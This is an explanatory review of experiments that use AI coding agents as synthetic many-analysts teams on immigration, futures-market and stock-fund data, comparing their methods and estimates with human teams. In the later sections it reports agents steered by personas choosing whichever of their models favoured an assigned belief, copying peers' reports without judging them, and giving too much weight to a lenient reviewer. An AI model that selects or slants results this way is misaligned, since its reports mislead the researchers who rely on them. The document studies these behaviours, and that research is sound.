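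Such estimates can differ because analysts choose different comparison groups. Suppose full-time work rises from 50 to 56 per cent among immigrants who qualify for DACA, and from 60 to 64 per cent in a comparison group that does not qualify. The estimated effect is 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points. An analyst who picks a comparison group in which the rate rose by only 1 point would report an effect of 5 points. In the first of their three tasks, Huntington-Klein and Portner let the teams choose the comparison group and which years between 2006 and 2016 to use.

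Two sets of estimates can share a median, and even an IQR, and still have very different tails. Huntington-Klein and Portner write that the human estimates in the first task were fairly similar in the centre of the distribution but included substantial outliers. If the agents' estimates lacked such outliers, the agents may have made fewer mistakes. In the second task, much of the human spread came from teams that departed from the prescribed design, and an agent that followed the instructions closely would produce fewer such estimates. The first task prescribed no design, so thin tails there could also mean that the agents never tried some unusual but defensible approaches.

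The similar medians are encouraging, but the models could have learned from the human study which designs and estimates were typical. That study appeared in early 2025, about a year before Grundl's comparison, and its data and code were public.

### Forty runs on immigration and social policy

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, the same question Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, on the same survey data and with the same prompt. Before running any analysis, each agent had to write a research plan of at most 750 words. It then carried out the plan, listed the estimate from every statistical model and gave a verdict on the hypothesis. The researchers compared the agents with 20 of the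 human teams, chosen at random.

The prompt described the agents as participants in a many-analysts study who had already replicated an earlier paper, which used logit models and found no general effect. The human teams had done that replication, but the agents had only read about it. The agents could also search the web, and only an instruction not to consult published results kept them from the human findings.

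Alizadeh and colleagues count every model that ran successfully and returned an estimate as a specification. Claude Code produced 1,058 specifications, an average of 53 per run, and Codex produced 359, an average of 18 per run. The 20 human teams produced 342, an average of 17 per team. The number varied widely between runs of the same agent. Three Codex runs stopped after two models, and one Claude Code run reached 107.

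*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, described the Claude Code figure as nearly three times more diversity. The later version describes it as nearly three times as many specifications, which is more accurate because the count largely measures how much work an agent did. For example, 90 per cent of Claude Code's plans proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out each time. With 20 countries, that check can add 20 models that differ only in which country is missing.

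Some models also appeared to be exact repeats, based on the researchers' coding of the methods. About 35 per cent of Claude Code's models matched another in the same group, compared with 26 per cent for Codex and 32 per cent for the human teams. Excluding every model with a match still leaves roughly 690 for Claude Code, 270 for Codex and 230 for the human teams, so repeats do not explain Claude Code's lead.

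### How alike the methods were

To compare the methods themselves, Alizadeh and colleagues described each model by 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it included Hungary, used a logit estimator or controlled for income. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair of models,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of decisions marked "yes" for the two models. The numerator counts the decisions that both models share and the denominator counts those that appear in at least one. If two models have 40 decisions each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. Identical models score 1.

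The table shows the median similarity within each group and the direction of the estimates. The percentages weight every team or run equally, however many models it produced.

| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Median similarity of two models in the group | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
| Significantly negative estimates | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
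| Estimates not significantly different from zero | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues say in their abstract that Codex matches human methodological diversity. Codex matched the human teams in the number of models per run, but its models were far more alike than the human ones. Claude Code was the agent that matched the human teams in how similar its models were to each other.

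None of the roughly 857,000 pairs of models from different groups agreed on all 174 decisions, and the closest agent and human models agreed on about 74 per cent of them. The median similarity between a Codex model and a human model was 0.45, about the same as between two human models. Claude Code's models were less similar to the human ones, with a median of 0.38.

Differences in coding may also have reduced the number of exact matches. The organisers of the original study coded the human models, while Alizadeh and colleagues coded the agents' models with automatic text searches, which they call approximate. If the two procedures code even one common decision differently, few models can match exactly. The automatic codes also appear to contain errors. They place 67 per cent of Codex's 359 models in runs that supported the hypothesis, but when the researchers read the conclusions themselves,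 they found that only 3 of the 20 runs supported it. No Codex run produced more than 58 models, so three runs could account for at most 174 models, or 48 per cent.

Another coding problem affects a claim about the two main measures of immigration, the stock of immigrants and the yearly flow. The paper reports that Claude Code's main specification usually included both measures and that no human model did. But its table of decisions marks 32 per cent of the human models, and none of Claude Code's, as including the second measure. The discrepancy may come from whether a team called the second measure a main variable or a control, which makes no difference to the regression.

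The broadest contrasts are probably more reliable. Logit models made up 62 per cent of the human models, 18 per cent of Claude Code's and none of Codex's, even though the prompt mentioned logit. Most of the agents' models used ordinary least squares, the standard linear regression, compared with only 8 per cent of the human models. Every agent model controlled for GDP per capita, but only 8 per cent of the human models did. Human teams also added countries more often, with 28 per cent of their models covering at least three in Eastern Europe, compared with 9 per cent of Claude Code's and 4 per cent of Codex's. The prompt asked for a focus on "advanced welfare-state democracies", which may explain why the agents added countries less often.

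Of the 174 decisions, 32 appeared in human models but never in an agent's, so running more models did not lead the agents to try every option the human teams had used. Only four decisions appeared in at least half of each agent's models but in fewer than a tenth of the human models.

### How the estimates compare with the human results

In all three groups, most estimates did not differ significantly from zero. The average effect was tiny for both agents, at −0.008 standard deviations. Only three Codex runs and two Claude Code runs supported the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues count a similar proportion of human teams, 8 of 72, as supporting it outright.

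Codex's significant estimates were split between negative and positive in nearly the same proportions as the human teams' estimates, but Claude Code's were not. About one human estimate in five was significantly positive, compared with one in 26 for Claude Code. The sample of 20 teams probably doesn't explain this difference, because 17 per cent of the estimates in the full human study were significantly positive. Someone who judged a new analysis against Claude Code's results would therefore think a positive finding was rare, although it was fairly common among human teams.

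Significance depends on the standard error as well as the estimate, so Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the estimates directly, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50 per cent of human estimates but 72 per cent of agent estimates fall below some value, and the gap is no larger anywhere else, D is 0.22. They calculated D for each of the six policy areas and for composite scales that combine several areas.

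For jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's estimates differed significantly from the human ones. Claude Code's estimates differed on housing (0.21), health (0.35) and the composite scale (0.38), where they were more tightly bunched than the human ones. Codex's estimates differed on old-age support (0.31) and the composite scale (0.35). The researchers suspect that both agents built the composite from a more uniform set of survey questions, while the human teams followed different theories about which questions belong together.

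A non-significant result does not mean that the distributions are closer. Claude Code's distance of 0.24 on income differences was not significant, but its smaller distance of 0.21 on housing was. The significance test also assumes independent estimates, and dozens of models from the same run are not independent. The distances are more informative than the significance results, and most are between about 0.2 and 0.4.

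### Diversity of methods and spread of estimates

Diversity of methods, meaning how much analysts' choices differ, can be high even when the spread of their estimates is low. Suppose a school assigns pupils to tutoring at random. One analyst compares the average final scores of the two groups. The other studies the gain in scores with a regression that controls for age, sex and class. If each makes ten coded decisions and they share only two, their similarity is 2/18, or 0.11. But random assignment makes the two groups alike, so both analysts find an effect of about 4 points.

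Now suppose that pupils choose whether to have tutoring, and the keenest sign up. Two analysts use the same pupils, outcome and regression. They share nine decisions, and one of them makes a tenth, to control for last year's grades. Their similarity is 9/10, but that one decision might reduce the estimated effect from 9 points to 1.

The immigration experiment shows that a synthetic team can match human teams in the variety of its methods but not in its results, or the reverse. Codex used more uniform methods than Claude Code, but its mix of negative and positive results was close to the human one. Claude Code's methods were as varied as the human teams', but its estimates clustered more closely around zero.

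Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how well 15 influential methodological decisions from the original study predicted the estimates. These decisions explained 16 per cent of the variance for Codex, 4 per cent for the human teams and 0.2 per cent for Claude Code. The choice between options therefore had a fairly regular effect on Codex's estimates but almost no regular effect on Claude Code's. As in the original study, interactions between decisions may explain some of the remaining variance.

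Analytic choices too small to be listed can also affect results. In a separate test without web access, the researchers asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the earlier paper on immigration. When given only the paper's methods section, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69 per cent of the coefficients and Codex for 78 per cent. They matched all the reported figures exactly in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. When given the original code, both agents reproduced the results in full.

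The published paper left out some routine details: how its authors had treated household incomes of 999,996, which one survey used to mean "no answer", how they had handled self-employment for people without a job, and how they had grouped levels of education. Runs that would usually be described as using the same method handled these details differently, and their samples varied by up to about 1,000 respondents.

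### Why the futures data gave a narrower picture

In all three experiments with a human benchmark, the AI estimates were in some respect less spread out than the human ones. The human distributions had wider tails in Grundl's comparison, the AI estimates had a smaller 10–90 range on five of the six futures hypotheses, and Claude Code rarely found the positive effects that some human teams reported. The results differ more on methods. All 158 runs of GPT-5.2 fitted a straight-line trend to the futures data, and none treated outliers, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents do not settle on a single strategy.

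Some of this disagreement comes from grouping the two agents together. OpenAI's models made rather uniform choices in both experiments, and the evidence for human-like variety comes mainly from Claude Code. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is also older than the other two models, which date from spring 2026.

The unit of comparison probably matters more. Each futures run gave one estimate per hypothesis, so estimates could vary only when runs made different choices. The immigration comparison pools every model, including alternatives that an agent tried within a single run. If all 20 runs used a linear model for their main result and a logit model as a check, the pooled models would be evenly split between the two even though every run made the same choices. The prompt encouraged this by asking for sensitivity analyses. Comparing only the main estimate from each run would be closer to the futures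 experiment and might show less variety. Some choices, such as controlling for GDP per capita, were as uniform as the straight-line trend.

The design of the immigration task also produced variety. The task had six outcomes, which agents could analyse singly or combined, and two main measures of immigration. Pairing each outcome with each measure gives 12 models before the analyst makes any decision about method. The futures runs also had six hypotheses, but Huang and colleagues compared the choices separately for each one.

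GPT-5.2's lack of access to the data is another possible cause, but access may not be enough. Gao and Xiao's Claude Code agents had the trading data for a large US stock fund, yet they never proposed some of the forks that human researchers did. On some hypotheses, a single fork explained up to 95 per cent of the variance between agents. This looks more like the futures result than the immigration one, which suggests that the topic also makes a difference.

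Software may have narrowed the choices in both experiments. The futures runs all had to produce a Python script. In the immigration study the agents could choose Python, R or Stata, but none used Stata, a commercial statistics package that the human teams used for 64 per cent of their models. Stata requires a licence, which the agents may not have had. About half of the human models were multilevel, meaning that they treated respondents as grouped within countries or years, compared with 8 per cent of Claude Code's models and none of Codex's. Stata has a standard command for multilevel logit models, which are harder to fit with the usual Python packages, so the agents' preference for linear regression may partly reflect the software available to them.

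An experiment could separate these explanations by running one agent on the futures task with and without letting it see the data, and with a choice of software, then comparing only the final estimates. Because the trades are confidential, the researchers would have to run an open-weight model on their own computers.

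## Repeated runs without a matching human team

Other studies measure how much AI analysts disagree on tasks that have no human benchmark. They cannot show whether human analysts would disagree to a similar degree, but the organisers are free to vary the settings, repeat the runs and follow the agents through several rounds of revision.

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that compared models' choices with a list of choices experts had approved. Gu and colleagues recruited 11 experienced analysts to work independently on 12 published research questions, including the one about red cards. The analysts then judged which of one another's decisions were justifiable, along with further suggestions from GPT-4. Gu and colleagues ran models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many times on each question and calculated their coverage, the share of the approved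 decisions that appear at least once in ten runs. The models covered less than 27 per cent of the decisions about preparing variables and less than 13 per cent of those about the statistical model and what to include in it. Coverage was consistently higher when a model worked as an agent and could explore the data before choosing, but most analyses remained basic.

### The same prompt, ten times

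Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a junior analyst's task using 12 yearly files that recorded 3,718 appointments to public bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to combine the files, mark reappointments, calculate each organisation's yearly reappointment rate, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a plot. The researchers used either one prompt for the whole task or one for each step, and set the temperature to 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. They ran each of the 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations ten times, but only 42 were distinct because GPT-5-mini does not accept a temperature setting. The models wrote scripts without seeing the output or correcting errors, which makes them simpler than the AI analysts in most other studies.

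Ten runs at a temperature of zero often produce different scripts, even though that setting should remove all randomness, because tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Cui and Alexander found that some runs at temperature zero led to different conclusions about the same question.

The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign, but most t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error, with values beyond about ±2 counting as significant) were close to zero, as in the researchers' own analysis. The t-statistic never exceeded 2 in runs with separate prompts for each step, and it did so in only a few single-prompt runs. Most runs therefore found no clear relationship.

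The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that the models followed a small number of distinct paths. Cui and Alexander trace the paths mainly to data preparation. For example, 1.5 per cent of the records have no organisation name. Grouping records by organisation with the usual Python command drops these records by default, while labelling them "unknown" first keeps them as an extra organisation. Models also differed in how they read the years and in which of several matching records they counted as the first appointment. Few analysts would mention such steps in a report.

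Agents that can run and correct their own code still reach different conclusions across repeated runs, even with much newer models. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether a forecasting model could beat the historical average. On 40 of the datasets, each agent did the task three times. Two runs on identical data reached different verdicts 12 per cent of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 15 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 per cent with GPT-6.1 Terra. For the open-weight Qwen3-32B, Liu's figures imply about 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

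Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. Liu had simulated the data, so the correct answer was known. In 110 datasets that contained no real predictor, Terra reported 44 per cent of the time that its model would beat the average, Opus 34 per cent and Sol 16 per cent. A standard statistical test found a predictor in 8 per cent of the same datasets.

### 150 agents on one stock fund

A yes-or-no verdict reveals little about the choices behind it. The most detailed evidence on those choices comes from *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Gao and Xiao launched 153 Claude Code agents, but two reached their spending limit and one produced nothing, which left 100 agents on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses about SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares, using every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024, about 7 billion rows. Each hypothesis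 stated that some feature of trading had not changed. The agents had to choose a measure of that feature, estimate its average yearly change and write a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words.

Coding agents can open files, so giving them separate prompts does not keep them independent. Agents in the trial runs copied from one another, and organisers could easily mistake this copying for genuine agreement. In the main experiment, each agent had a private workspace and could read the trading data but not change it.

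The agents reported their results in different units. Some fitted a straight line to the measure itself, and others fitted one to its logarithm, where the slope is roughly a percentage change. A separate Opus 4.6 agent read each analyst's code and data and converted all the estimates to per cent per year. Small differences remain after conversion. For example, the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, fell from about 0.49 to 0.28 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) over nine years. Those two endpoints give a yearly decline of 6.2 per cent on the logarithmic scale and 6.1 per cent of the average level on the straight-line scale.

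The table shows the agents' first results, before any feedback. The estimates and IQRs are in per cent per year. The last column gives the IQRs among agents that chose the same option at the fork named in the third column.

| Hypothesis | Median | Influential fork | Variance explained by the fork | IQR, all agents | IQR, same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Market efficiency | −0.06 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 16% | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |
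| H2 Quoted spread | −6.21 | Straight line or logarithm | 88% | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| H3 Realised spread | 4.75 | How to weight trades | 14% | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 |
| H4 Trading volume | 5.84 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| H5 Volatility | 3.08 | Straight line or logarithm | 21% | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| H6 Price impact | −10.31 | Which measure of impact | 62% | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 |

The H6 range in the last column leaves out six agents that used a third measure and varied more. On four of the six hypotheses, the IQR was more than three times the median agent's standard error, so the agents' choices mattered much more than sampling error.

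Nearly all the disagreement about trading volume came from one ambiguous term. The instructions asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1 per cent a year, while 60 measured it in shares and found a decline of about 4.6 per cent. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both answers are correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and the price rose fast enough to outweigh the fall in shares traded. Within each group the agents hardly differed, with an IQR of 0.25 for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

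The overall IQR of 10.69 is the distance between the two groups. The lowest 60 estimates all come from agents that counted shares, so the 25th percentile falls among these and the 75th among the dollar estimates. An IQR can also be small when a sizeable minority finds the opposite result. If only 30 of the 150 agents had counted shares, both percentiles would have fallen among the dollar estimates and the IQR would have been a fraction of a point, even though a fifth of the agents would still have found a decline. The same proportion of the Opus agents, ten of 50, counted shares.

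The agents' measures of market efficiency differed in several ways. Some agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement predicts the next, and others used a variance ratio. Among those that used autocorrelation, the median estimate was +1.6 per cent a year for agents that used its absolute value and −0.6 per cent for those that kept its sign. These results need not contradict each other. Autocorrelation is zero in a perfectly efficient market, so a move from −0.02 to −0.04 indicates a loss of efficiency, and it lowers the signed value while raising the absolute value.

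### Each model's habits

Many of the choices depended on the model. The table shows the percentage of agents on each model that took a given option.

| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| H1: autocorrelation | 87 | 0 |
| H1: variance ratio | 13 | 100 |
| H2: logarithm | 10 | 86 |
| H3: all trades weighted equally | 79 | 18 |
| H4: volume in dollars | 50 | 80 |
| H5: logarithm | 31 | 88 |
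| H6: price impact of individual trades | 47 | 74 |
| Monthly data | 6 | 28 |

The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses. Gao and Xiao call each model's stable preferences its "empirical style". Because of these styles, the spread of a synthetic team's estimates depends partly on how many agents of each model the organisers include. With Opus alone, the disagreement over autocorrelation and variance ratios would have disappeared.

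In November, Gao and Xiao added a check with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, running GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The Codex and Claude Code agents agreed closely where the instructions defined the measure clearly. The median change in the quoted spread was −6.2 per cent a year for both, and volatility rose by 2.9 per cent a year for Codex and 3.1 per cent for Claude Code. But on trading volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares. Their IQR was 1.69, compared with 10.69 for the Claude agents. The one Codex agent that counted dollars found growth of 5.8 per cent a year, close to the Claude agents' result. Nearly all the Codex agents had interpreted an ambiguous question the same way, so their low IQR didn't show that another interpretation existed.

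The agents did not use some options that human researchers use. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, on either the original or the logarithmic scale. None averaged relative changes, the most common method among the #fincap teams. The instructions may have encouraged this choice, because they asked for an average yearly change and gave an example with a standard error. Averaging relative changes is biased on noisy daily data, so its absence may have improved the estimates, but it also means that the agents' results cannot represent the full range of human practice.

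Of the Claude Code agents, which could inspect their data, 15 per cent removed or limited extreme values, about half the share among the human teams in #fincap. GPT-5.2 never did so in the futures experiment. Seeing the data may therefore make agents more likely to deal with outliers, although the model and the market also differed between the two experiments.

### Written reviews changed the analyses but not the spread

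After this first stage, the agents revised their work twice. In the second stage, two AI reviewers, one on Sonnet and one on Opus, scored each report from 0 to 10 on every hypothesis and described the main weaknesses of its methods. Each agent then submitted a new version. In the third stage, every agent received the five highest-scoring revised reports and revised its own again. The table gives the IQR at each stage, in per cent per year.

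| Hypothesis | Stage 1: independent work | Stage 2: after written reviews | Stage 3: after top reports | Change from stage 1 to stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | +134% |
| H2 Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | −98% |
| H3 Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | −43% |
| H4 Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 0% |
| H5 Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | +78% |
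| H6 Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | −80% |

The written reviews did not reduce the IQR on any hypothesis, although the agents did respond to them. Between the first two stages, 42 per cent of the agents changed a measure and 44 per cent moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point. The changes had no common direction, with 28 per cent of the estimates across the six hypotheses moving towards the median and 36 per cent moving away. For example, if one reviewer persuades an agent to count shares instead of dollars and another persuades a different agent to do the reverse, both agents make a major revision but the spread can stay the same.

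Peer review made no difference to the human teams in the DACA study either, so its weak effect on the agents may not be specific to AI.

It could come from poor reviews or from poor use of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which followed agents through two research projects, suggests poor use. Most AI reviews of the agents' drafts were unfavourable, but the agents did not reconsider their data or methods, and they gave too much weight to the one lenient reviewer. Gao and Xiao's agents failed differently. They changed their methods readily, but no one checked whether the reviews those agents received were correct.

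### The top-rated reports and the evidence for imitation

The five top-rated reports had a much stronger effect, but they did not always bring the agents closer together. The IQR fell for three hypotheses, stayed the same for one and rose for two. Gao and Xiao emphasise a fall in the IQR of 80 to 99 per cent, which they found mainly among agents that used the same measure. For trading volume, for example, the IQR fell from 0.25 to 0.007 among agents that counted dollars and from 0.11 to 0.001 among those that counted shares, but the gap between the two groups remained.

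Four of the five top reports measured price impact by how far the price moved after each trade. The fifth used the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a price movement by the volume traded. Of the 60 agents that had started with the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to the majority's measure, and all 84 agents that already used the majority's measure kept it. The agents may have imitated the majority, or they may have read the reports and concluded that the majority was right.

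The results for trading volume are harder to explain as learning. Two of the top reports counted shares, two counted dollars and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had started with shares switched to dollars. Another 17 agents switched to the number of trades, which no agent had used at first. If the reports had contained a good argument for shares, the agents already counting shares should have kept doing so. Movement in both directions suggests that the agents copied a choice without judging whether it was better than their own.

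Only 14 of the 150 agents ended with their original measure. If each agent had copied one of the top five reports at random, about 60 would have, because two of the five reports used that measure. The result therefore doesn't fit Gao and Xiao's description of it as a near-random shuffle. The agents may have taken the request for "another revised version" as a request to change something. Separating this effect from imitation would have required a group of agents that revised their reports again without seeing the top five.

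On volatility, copying changed the agents' estimates. The top reports included separate adjustments for 2020 and 2022, two turbulent years. These adjustments may be reasonable, but only 1 per cent of agents made them when working alone. After copying, 96 per cent did. The median estimate of volatility growth was at first about 3.1 per cent a year. With the adjustments, it was 0.21 per cent for agents that fitted a straight line to the original values and 1.18 per cent for those that used logarithms. Agents on the same scale agreed almost perfectly, but the IQR rose because the adjustments affected the two scales differently.

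Estimates of market efficiency became more divided for a similar reason. Of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation, 62 switched to a variance ratio, as in some of the top reports, but they did not all calculate it the same way. Agents that kept the sign of the ratio's deviation from 1 found a rise of about 5.5 per cent a year, while those that ignored the sign found almost no change. Among the 25 agents that stayed with autocorrelation, the IQR fell from 7.16 to 0.13, so not all the convergence came from agents changing measures.

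The AI reviewers' preferences may also have influenced these results, because their scores determined which reports everyone saw. For trading volume, the IQR was 0.82 in the top-scoring third of reports and 10.60 in the bottom third. Gao and Xiao attribute this gap to reviewers giving higher scores to reports that used dollars, the more common choice. They acknowledge that the top reports may have spread such preferences through the whole group, but they did not test this.

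### No human teams on the same data

The experiment followed the design of #fincap, but the agents analysed SPY, which trades on at least 16 US venues, whereas the human teams had analysed futures traded on one European exchange. Only the hypothesis on market efficiency appears in both studies. To test it, 37 per cent of the human teams and 58 per cent of the agents used autocorrelation, and the rest used a variance ratio. The agents' IQR was smaller, but the two IQRs come from different markets and periods, so the difference does not show that agents disagree less than humans. The matched futures comparison is better evidence on whether they do.

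The convergence figures are not comparable either. The 47 per cent fall in spread among the humans covers all the teams, whereas the 80 to 99 per cent fall among the agents occurred mostly within groups that had already settled on one measure.

Gao and Xiao nevertheless suggest that disagreement among agents may set a lower bound on disagreement among human researchers. They argue that agents disagree because the question is ambiguous, so humans would disagree there too, and that humans also differ in training and incentives. They had no human results to test this against. The bound can be tested in the futures data, and it fails for clients' use of market orders, where the AI runs had the larger interquartile range, probably because of coding mistakes. Agents can also split more evenly than humans over a real ambiguity, as they did between contracts and euros. Random draws and coding errors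 can therefore create disagreement that competent researchers would not share.

Agents can also share an error, which cannot be detected by measuring how much their results vary. To estimate the realised spread or price impact, an analyst must work out whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade. The usual method works poorly for SPY, where trades follow one another within fractions of a millisecond and the quoted spread is often one cent. None of the 150 agents checked how accurately it had classified the trades.

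Gao and Xiao also propose running agents before a human study to find questions that need clearer wording. This does not require the agents' spread to match the human one. Organisers who saw the split over trading volume, for instance, would know to specify dollars or shares. Agreement among agents is a less reliable sign that a question is clear, since 34 of 35 Codex agents counted shares without being told to.

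## Experiments that change the analyst's stated belief or model

If human teams that expect an effect also tend to find one, their belief may be the cause, or they may differ from the other teams in something else, such as training or discipline. Researchers who use AI analysts can rule out those other differences by giving every analyst the same model, data and question and changing only the persona, a prompt that states the analyst's belief or attitude towards the hypothesis. Three research teams did this in 2026, and their results differ on how much a stated belief matters.

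### Five personas on three datasets

Bertran and colleagues (February 2026) assigned five personas to each of four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. They ran every pairing on three datasets, for a total of 4,946 runs, or about 82 for each of the 60 combinations of persona, model and dataset.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
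| The red-card records | Referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players |
| A 2025 randomised trial of AI help for programmers | AI help makes programming tasks take longer | Ratio of average completion time with AI to average time without it, allowing for differences between programmers |
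| US election surveys, 1948 to 2020 | People who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely | Standardised regression coefficient of TV news on the mismatch between ideology and policy views |

The trial was recent, so the models were less likely to recall its results than the famous red-card findings. Bertran and colleagues also reversed the direction of the trial's original hypothesis. The models were unlikely to recall results for the election surveys, and analyzing these surveys required harder choices, such as how to measure the mismatch and which election years to combine. The estimates from the surveys ranged from negative to positive, even among the analyses that the AI auditor accepted.

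One persona was neutral, a second suspected that the hypothesis was false, and a third was already convinced that it was true. The other two sought to confirm the hypothesis and had instructions to search widely for the most favourable result they could defend. In the stronger version, a favourable result was the main goal.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from the most sceptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one on all three datasets and with all four models. The gap between these two personas was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. Analysts who doubted the hypothesis and analysts who believed it differed only modestly by comparison. On the red-card and programming data, both groups' p-values were nearly the same as those of the neutral analysts. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme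 if there were no effect, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant.) Similarly, in the original red-card study, the team leaders' beliefs correlated only weakly with their results.

But the prompts differed in more than attitude. The confirmation-seeking prompts replaced the standard instructions and steered agents toward statistical conventions that make support easier to find. A one-sided test, for example, counts only evidence in the predicted direction, so a p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.04 with no change to the data or the model. The sceptical prompt required overwhelming evidence before the agent accepted the hypothesis. The gap of 34 to 66 points therefore measures the effect of whole prompts, including their standards of proof. The gap narrowed but did not close when Bertran and colleagues counted only the runs that the auditor accepted.

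Changing the model also changed the conclusions. Under the same persona, the four models often supported the hypothesis at substantially different rates on the red-card and programming data. Their rates were close on the election surveys, but individual runs can disagree even when the rates are similar. If two models each support a hypothesis in 40 per cent of runs, one run from each will reach different verdicts 48 per cent of the time.

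### Opposing beliefs and a hundred models per agent

Miao, Pritchard and Zou found a much larger effect of belief in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026). They chose four questions on which human researchers have disagreed: whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harm teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and gave each one to 20 agents, all running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Every prompt ended with the same request for a rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result.

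Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results and used what it had learned so far to plan the next ten. After the last round it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. A complete run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with human teams from the study by Breznau and colleagues. George Borjas and Nate Breznau had reanalysed that study and found that teams' results tended to agree with their prior views. Among the 42 teams with a clear position, the estimates of the anti-immigration and pro-immigration groups differed by 0.028 on average. That is a difference of 2.8 points in the estimated change in support for welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, which Miao and colleagues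 report as 72 per cent of the human gap.

The two gaps are similar in size but measure slightly different things. Miao and colleagues labelled a human team "anti-immigration" if it had strongly believed the hypothesis beforehand, but a researcher can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare. The agents' personas combined a political position with a view of what the evidence shows. The human gap is also only a correlation, whereas the prompt caused the agents' gap.

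The difference in statistical significance was far larger. Miao and colleagues compared the reported Z statistics, which are read like t-statistics. The anti-immigration agents' average was 5.7 below the pro-immigration agents' average, a gap nearly nine times the 0.6 between the human groups. The agents' estimates were no further apart than the human teams' estimates, so the difference must come mainly from smaller standard errors. The agents' models had 95 per cent confidence intervals about 0.014 wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 0.0036. A difference of 0.020 is more than five times that. Someone who read only the agents' final reports could therefore see two groups of confident analysts contradicting each other, whereas the human reports showed much weaker opposition.

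### A gap without a real relationship

Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after randomly reassigning the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still differed, by 0.008.

This can happen because an analyst who tries many models will find some positive and some negative results by chance. Suppose the true effect is zero and an agent fits 100 models whose estimates vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to their standard error. On average, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors above zero and the lowest about 2.5 below, so an agent that reports the highest will differ from one that reports the lowest by about five standard errors. Models fitted to the same data are far from independent, so the gap would be smaller in practice,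 but it could still arise by chance.

The other three questions showed the same pattern on real data. Agents that believed in the benefits of coffee reported more favourable effects than their opponents. Those that believed in an effect of social media or gut bacteria reported larger effects than the sceptics. On immigration, the gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. It persisted when they required every agent to use the same estimand, the effect of the stock of immigrants on a combined score for welfare support.

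### Exploration first, then selection

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could trace when the two groups' estimates diverged. In the first round, the groups' average estimates were nearly identical on all four questions. Bias through exploration widened the gap over the following rounds, as the agents saw results and decided what to try next. Bias through selection came at the end, when the agents tended to choose a model that suited their assigned belief better than the average tenth-round model did.

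Suppose the gap between two groups is 0.001 in the first round and 0.009 in the tenth, and the gap between their chosen results is 0.020. Exploration then contributes 0.008 (0.009 − 0.001) and selection contributes 0.011 (0.020 − 0.009). Miao and colleagues used this calculation and found that both exploration and selection contributed substantially on every question.

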